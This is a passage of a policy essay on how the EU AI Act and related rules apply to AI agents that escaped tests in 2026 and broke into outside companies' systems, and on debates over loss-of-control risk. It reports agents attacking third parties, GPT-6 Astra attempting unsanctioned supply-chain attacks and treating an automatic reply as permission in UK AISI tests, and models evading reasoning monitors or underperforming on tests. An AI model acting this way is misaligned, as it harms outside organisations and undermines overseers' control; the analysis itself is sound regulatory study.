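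A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems. According to Euractiv, OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in.

The law is unclear on whether OpenAI should have reported the other two. Article 55 requires reports only of "serious incidents", which the Act defines for AI systems by the same four kinds of harm that the maker of the exam program has to report. An agent that enters a server and copies a file may cause none of them. Signatories of the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, but the company makes the initial decision on whether a breach is serious.

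Herbosch and Bastians conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, so at least one of the Office's advisers sees a gap in the rules.

### Whether the Act applies to a model under test

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that the Act exempts research before release and so does not cover models still in testing. An unnamed Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

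The Commission had gone further in September. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. These positions lead to different results:

| Case | Lawyers' reading | Official in October | Commission in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model stays inside its test environment | Act does not apply | Act does not apply | Act applies |
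| An unreleased model escapes and affects the EU market | Act does not apply | Act applies | Act applies |
| An unreleased model escapes but affects only companies elsewhere | Act does not apply | Act probably does not apply | Act applies |
| A model already on sale in the EU escapes during a new test | Act applies | Act applies | Act applies |

#### The case for the exemption

The lawyers' reading of Article 2 is plainer. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) covers providers that place them on the EU market. That means supplying them there for the first time as part of a business, and an agent that breaks into a server does not supply anything to a customer.

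Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market. Article 3(63) excludes a model used for those purposes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 55 applies only to models that meet that definition, so it probably does not cover an unreleased model.

The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) quotes it. This most naturally refers to the ways a provider can offer a model, such as a download or an online service, and does not make an escape count as placing the model on the market.

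The official's phrase about affecting the EU market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on that market. But the definition describes the risks a provider must assess, not when the Act starts to apply.

One sentence in Article 2(8) gives the official better support. It provides that the exclusion for testing does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the conditions were real once OpenAI's agents were attacking an actual company. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, meant to collect data and check compliance, and OpenAI did not plan a trial on Hugging Face. A judge might still be reluctant to let a company that failed to contain its test avoid rules that apply to one that planned a trial outside the laboratory.

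A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a developer that hopes to sell its model would struggle to rely on it.

#### The case for covering development

The Commission's best argument comes from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. The word "development" would seem to have little purpose if the Act never covered anything before release.

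The Code supports the same conclusion. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the Code's provisions on a model's entire life, including development before release. Under the Code, a company must find the risks acceptable even to continue developing a model. The duty to notify the Commission of a model can also begin before release, according to the Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

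The lawyers can answer each point. "Development" may refer to work on a model that is already on sale, or to risks that a provider must have dealt with by the time it releases a model. The Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. A company may have to give notice of a model during training without taking on every other duty that day.

These answers are strongest for a model that never reaches the market. If the company later sells the model in the EU, it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, and the Commission can reasonably ask how the company controlled the risks of developing it. A test in July could then be evidence of inadequate safeguards. A company that cancels a model after an escape, as OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, has a better legal defence than one that goes ahead with the model. This difference makes sense in a law about products, but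 it does not help the organisation whose systems the agents entered.

#### Models that a company uses itself

A company may also use a model itself before selling it. Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI for dangerous behaviour, calls this "internal deployment". GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers such use unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research, but arguably does not cover testing before internal use. He accepts that the question is open. One of his arguments is that the Act covers systems that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union". This argument is stronger for a programming agent that OpenAI's staff used in a European office than for one they used only in San Francisco. It also concerns AI systems, so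 applying it to the underlying model requires a further step.

On this reading, whether the Act covers the agents depends largely on how the company was using them before they escaped. They would fall outside the Act if the company had built them only for a test, but the exemption would be harder to claim if its engineers already relied on the same model every day.

Much of this argument does not arise under California's Senate Bill 53, because it explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The EU legislature could have included a similarly explicit requirement but did not, which favours the companies' side of the argument.

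#### What the Commission needs to establish

The dispute may matter less if the models were already on sale. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, and that the tests went back to April. Anthropic began supplying Mythos 5 to selected customers in June. If it tested a model after placing it on the EU market, the exemption for research before release would not cover that test. ECO reports that the Commission has asked the companies which models were involved, and the dates of the tests will be just as important.

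OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident could also count against the company, because it may suggest that OpenAI thought the Act required one. But a careful company may report an incident without accepting that the law requires it to.

The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for the Hugging Face break-in or the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, because these happened before its power to fine model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 55 already applied, but EU law generally does not allow an authority to impose a penalty that was not available when the conduct took place. The Commission would have a safer case against a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a test environment that the company had still not secured.

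The current text is better read as exempting a model that was never sold or used outside testing. The Commission has a good case if the model was already on the market or reached it later. Of the three positions, the official's rule that an escape by itself makes the Act apply has the least support in the text, though it matches the danger most closely.

### What a restriction could achieve

Suppose agents running on an unreleased model break into a European hospital's computers. The developer shuts the model down the next day and starts testing a new one. The Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern its supply to customers, and this model has no customers. An order could prevent a later release in the EU, but it would not make the developer's next test safer.

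Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised this problem with Soares. He said a provider can reply that it has fixed the fault or moved to another model, so the more important question is how to prevent the next incident. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

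In the hospital example, such a limit would be far more useful than a recall. The developer could continue its research on computers with no outside connection, and an independent expert could check the isolation before the next test. The Commission might request this under its power to demand measures against a systemic risk. But an evaluation of the model would first have to raise a serious concern, and evaluating the model would be difficult if the developer had deleted it. If the research exemption applied, the Commission could not use that power.

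The Commission has influence over companies that sell other products in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to keep selling there, and either could make binding promises about how it isolates its tests. But the Commission could not normally withdraw a safe product to punish a company for a dangerous experiment with a different model, because that would be disproportionate. A developer that sold nothing in the EU would have little reason to make such promises.

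Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the necessary legal powers but needs more political support, money and expertise. He listed model access, evaluations, required safeguards and restrictions on dangerous models "placed on the EU market", a condition that an unreleased model does not meet. He also wants clearer rules, backed by fines, to discourage irresponsible conduct, rather than a ban on research.

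The victims may have other remedies. Article 2(8) requires exempt research to comply with other EU law, so an exemption from the AI Act does not permit anyone to enter someone else's computers. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed Soares to the EU's directive on liability for defective products, which lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether that should be enough for AI, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. A developer that had given its agents an internet connection by mistake would find the second test much harder to pass.

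Liability pays for damage after it has happened. To prevent damage, lawmakers could narrow the research exemption for models above the Act's computing threshold. Developers would then have to isolate risky tests and report every escape, even if they never intend to sell the model. They would object that this brings research under a law meant for products and could slow the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. A rule limited to containment and reporting would still let them choose what to study, and smaller research projects would remain exempt.

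## The claim that AI could escape human control

Some researchers warn that AI could escape human control and even end humanity. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. People can lose control of an AI system without humanity being endangered, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.

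Suppose a researcher sent this warning to everyone who makes decisions under the AI Act, from the firm with the hiring tool to the AI Office, and asked them to keep AI off the market until someone had shown that people can control it. Most recipients could not act on the request, even if they agreed with it.

### Why the warning cannot stop a hiring tool or a scan reader

A program that ranks job applications has no obvious way to cause human extinction, even if recruiters misuse it. Under Article 9, the firm that develops the program also needs to assess only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the program's design or technical information for customers. Redesigning the program would not make AI in general safer.

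The notified body that examines a scan reader is in a similar position, because the letter contains no evidence about how many tumours the software misses. If the body refused a certificate because of the letter, the company could appeal and would almost certainly win. A national market surveillance authority also needs a reason to think a particular system is dangerous.

The rules for these products address human control on a small scale by requiring that recruiters be able to override the hiring tool and stop it. A stop button is enough if the program cannot interfere with it, which is a safe assumption for a hiring tool. The letter questions that assumption for much more capable AI.

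If the firm had built its hiring tool on a frontier model, the letter would be relevant to that model, but the model's developer, not the firm, would have to deal with it.

### How the warning enters the rules for frontier models

The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions neither loss of control nor extinction, but a frontier model that escaped human control could meet all of its conditions. One condition is a significant impact on the EU market, which reflects the Act's main legal basis, the EU's power to regulate its internal market.

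A company could object that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm, and that nobody can reasonably foresee extinction. This objection is harder to make about loss of control, because Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, lists dangers already identified in international discussions. These include unintended loss of control over models that don't follow human intentions, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create legal duties.

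The Code of Practice goes further for the companies that have signed it. Appendix 1.4 lists loss of control as one of the four risks they must always assess, even if they consider it far-fetched. The appendix describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

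This description is broad. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither the Code nor California's Senate Bill 53 defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight. An agent that ignores a stop command for ten minutes and one that nobody can ever stop could both qualify. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, therefore treat loss of control as a matter of degree.

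### From a warning to a decision

A developer that has signed the Code has to turn the letter into something it can test. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Stage | What the warning becomes | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | AI could escape human control and end humanity | |
| Scenario | The model copies itself to rented computers and keeps running after the company shuts down the original | Other ways in which people could lose control |
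| Capability | The model can complete tasks such as breaking out of a closed environment, renting a server and copying its files there | Whether the model would do this without being told to |
| Tier | The model completes 22 of 50 tasks; with a safety margin of five, the company counts 27, which is in tier 2 (20 to 34 tasks) | How likely the disaster is |
| Decision | The company releases the model, but blocks its access to its own files and monitors what it does | What other companies' models might do |

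The company must write "appropriate" scenarios, but it decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. It has less freedom over the tiers. According to Samwald and colleagues, a company may use other criteria for a risk that is unsuited to tiers, but not for any of the four listed risks. Loss of control is one of those four, so the company needs measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached.

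OpenAI went through similar stages with GPT-6 Astra under its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the model attacked a web browser, escaped the closed environment in which the browser runs pages, and executed commands on the computer itself. After an investigation, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. It then required safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. The threshold determined which safeguards the model needed but did not rule out a release.

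### What one company's assessment leaves out

Many warnings are about AI as a whole, and these fare worst. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes possible paths to losing control, ranging from a model that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's computers to "gradual disempowerment". On the gradual path, people might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take back control, without any model needing to escape.

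Suppose banks, ministries and newspapers come to depend on models from ten companies. Each model passes its tests and follows its instructions. After some years, no one in these organisations can do the work without AI or check whether the AI is doing it well. Testing any one model would not reveal the problem.

Similarly, an AI developer's staff could become unable to reliably check, reverse or stop the changes that AI makes to the company's internal code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* considers this scenario and notes that most existing frameworks concentrate instead on faults in the model, such as deception.

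Small risks can add up. If each new frontier model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, its developer might consider that acceptable. If companies released 50 such models and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5%. No company has to decide whether 5% is acceptable, because each judges only its own models.

The Code requires companies to consider wider developments, such as forecasts of general trends, and to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The AI Office also follows the field, and in November 2026 it presented an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum, as Uuk reports. But the Act has no procedure for restricting a model on the grounds that too many similar models exist.

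### Two experts who disagree by a factor of 10,000

Suppose the company asks two experts how likely it is that releasing its model will lead to human extinction. They agree that about 8 billion people would die, but not on the probability:

| | Probability | Expected deaths (probability × 8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 in 100 | 80,000,000 |
| Second expert | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |

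Their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 10,000. The company cannot settle on one figure simply by averaging them, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which suits numbers of very different sizes, is 1 in 10,000, or about 50 times lower.

Experience would not settle the question quickly either. If the first expert were right, the clearest proof would be a disaster. If companies released 300 such models without one, that would count against her, because she would have given such a run only about a 5% chance. But later models would probably be more capable than earlier ones, so she could reply that the earlier releases proved little. The same 300 releases would be almost no help in deciding whether the second expert's figure should be 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

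Multiplying probability by severity also gives extreme results when the severity is this high. Even the second expert's estimate implies 8,000 expected deaths, which no regulator would accept from a chatbot. A probability of one in a trillion would imply less than one hundredth of an expected death. The decision would depend on whether the true probability was closer to one in a million or one in a trillion, and nobody can measure that.

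The Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it lets them do so in words. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a risk rated "unlikely" in probability and "high" in impact. Two experts could both accept that rating even if one considers the danger 10,000 times greater than the other does, and the report to the AI Office would not show their disagreement.

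### What the tiers assume instead

With tiers, the company can decide without settling on a probability. Both experts can accept that the model completed 22 of the 50 tasks. If the model had completed none, even the first expert might agree that it could not copy itself to another computer. Tiers therefore work best when a model is clearly too weak to cause the harm.

The experts would still disagree about where to set the limits. The first might hold back any model that completed ten tasks, while the second might release one that completed 45. Someone has to judge how dangerous a model with each score would be, but doesn't have to state a probability. METR's template for such frameworks lists the potential scale and probability of harm among the grounds for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

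Tiers are also reliable only if the test covers the abilities a model would need to escape and the model performs as well as it can. A capable model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The Code includes this behaviour in its definition of deception, and companies are supposed to look for it, but a test score alone will not reveal it.

If the model reaches a higher tier, the company relies on safeguards that have to work against the model as well as hackers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows what the model can do rather than how it normally behaves. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

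The Code requires companies to base tiers on what a model can do, and allows them to also consider what it tends to do. Companies must examine those tendencies elsewhere in their assessments, but a company that learned its model often ignored the limits of a task could still leave the model in the same tier.

### How often GPT-6 Astra ignored its limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this tendency in GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. It based the test on a July 2026 incident, in which AI agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and on similar incidents elsewhere. AISI published the results on 28 September.

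In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model a hacking exercise, a list of the networks it was allowed to attack and, in most cases, a summary of earlier failed attempts. The model seemed to have internet access by accident, but another AI model made up all the responses from computers and people, so Astra could not harm anyone. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off.

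They looked for supply-chain attacks, in which a hacker hides malicious code in software that the target uses. In a typical case, Astra noticed that the target used a freely available program maintained by volunteers. Astra then wrote malicious code, created a false identity and asked the maintainer to add the code to the program. Some runs ended early because the model could not pass a simulated test meant to keep out bots.

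| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 (fewer scenarios) | 0% |

The researchers then took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to break the rules in early testing and added a sentence stating that anything not on the list was off limits. Such attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to four in 49, so clearer instructions prevented most of them but not all. With so few runs, the true rate in these scenarios with the added sentence could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

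In the same ten scenarios, without the added sentence, Astra sent a request for permission in 82% of runs, while the two older models never did. Astra always received an automatic reply telling it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as permission, sometimes after writing that the reply was probably automatic.

These figures do not show how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. The researchers chose situations likely to provoke an attack, and OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the attacks. Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, which it sometimes gave as a reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real. In one case, it argued that a code must be fake because it had 63 characters instead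 of 64, but the code did have 64. Whatever the reason, Astra broke the rules of the exercise, which is good evidence that it did not reliably follow instructions but weaker evidence about what it would do to real targets.

Astra was trying to complete the exercise it had been given, so the results also do not show a model pursuing its own aims. The researcher who wrote the letter could cite the test as evidence that a model may ignore a limit that prevents it from completing a task. But AISI did not test whether Astra would copy itself, resist being shut down or keep control once people tried to take it back.

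OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results can be true, because the tests covered different situations. But a regulator that had seen only OpenAI's summary would have missed a more than fourfold increase in one dangerous kind of behaviour. OpenAI later added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

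AISI published a test of pure ability on 1 December. It told the models to take over a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

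The network had no security staff to notice the attack, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

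The two tests make it more plausible that an AI agent could break out of a poorly secured environment without being told to. Estimating the probability of extinction would also require estimates of how often developers fail to contain their models, whether people would notice in time, whether they could stop the model and how much lasting damage it could do. Such tests are also limited in what they can find. AISI built the September test from incidents that had already happened, and it calls detecting entirely new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

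### How much proof EU law requires

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have fully established it. The EU treaties mention it in connection with the environment, and EU courts also apply it to public health. The Code's preamble recognises its importance when scientific data do not allow a complete assessment of a systemic risk. Companies identifying risks should therefore consider where AI research and use seem to be heading.

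The leading case on its limits concerned antibiotics in animal feed. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made the drug, argued that the evidence was too weak, and the EU's scientific advisers had found no immediate risk to public health. In September 2002 the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99). It rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by the UN Environment Programme.

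The court did not require conclusive proof that the risk was real or that the harm would be serious. But it held that authorities may not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" (quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, an analysis of the case law). They first need a scientific assessment of how likely and how serious the harm would be.

A letter that only warns of extinction would not meet this standard. The evidence on antibiotics was incomplete, but scientists had found resistant bacteria and could explain how the resistance might reach people. There is now comparable evidence that AI agents sometimes exceed their limits. Researchers have measured this in simulations, and agents have broken into real companies. The evidence for the later steps, from an escaped agent to human extinction, is much weaker.

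The Commission would therefore find it easier to defend a requirement to isolate dangerous tests than a recall of every frontier model. It would still need a legal power, such as the one in Article 93, because the precautionary principle affects how an authority may use its powers but does not create new ones.

Parliament and the Council have more freedom. In the Pfizer case, judges gave the Council wide discretion and looked mainly for obvious errors. Slowing the development of AI as a whole would require a new EU law, so the researcher's letter should go to the legislature, although even a new law would need more than conjecture behind it.

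### Whether to act before there is proof

Experts disagree about when, if ever, AI that actively undermines human control will become a significant risk, as the House of Lords Library notes in a briefing. They also disagree about what governments should do in the meantime.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues argue for early action. They say that AI may advance faster than governments can write laws, and that some harm would be irreversible, so society could not learn from its mistakes. They also argue that developers should have to show that their models are safe enough, instead of the public having to prove that they are dangerous. The paper proposes rules that tighten automatically when models reach certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. The Code's tiers resemble this idea,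 and Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code.

This argument does not depend on an exact probability. An airline would ground an aircraft if one of two competent engineers gave it a 1 in 100 chance of crashing, even if the other put the chance at 1 in 1,000,000. Regulators also should not have to wait for a serious accident. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that campaigns for stricter rules, told Soares that regulators should not ignore loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot". Her remark appeared in a July article that also covered the Hugging Face break-in.

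The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecasters can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory or on their own judgement. AI has never caused an extinction, and no accepted theory predicts when it would. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and nobody can check how good they are at predicting an event that can happen only once. The comparison with the aircraft fails because the engineers can base their estimates on tests of parts and studies of earlier crashes.

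In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments owe citizens reasons they can examine before limiting what people may build or publish, and that a risk estimate based on intuition is not such a reason. They warn that strict licensing could leave a few large companies in control of the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they prefer measures that help across a wide range of possible futures, such as better computer security, incident reporting and preparations for recovering from attacks.

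The campaign groups' open letter to EU leaders calls the 2026 attacks by AI agents loss-of-control incidents. A critic could instead call them failures of ordinary computer security, since one developer had left a test connected to the internet. Both descriptions are partly right. Poor security made the attacks possible, and the AISI results suggest that newer models may be more likely to exploit such weaknesses.

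Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about the numbers. The Commission should not recall a model because one expert puts the risk at 1 in 100, when nobody can check the figure. But a risk that nobody can measure may still be large, and waiting for proof could also cause harm. This justifies precautions that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, such as isolating dangerous tests, giving outside evaluators access and reporting escapes. Both experts in the example could support these.

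The two experts would disagree about halting all frontier development. Even a long delay would probably be justified if the first expert is right, but if the second is right, it could cause more deaths than it prevented, for instance by holding up the discovery of new medicines.
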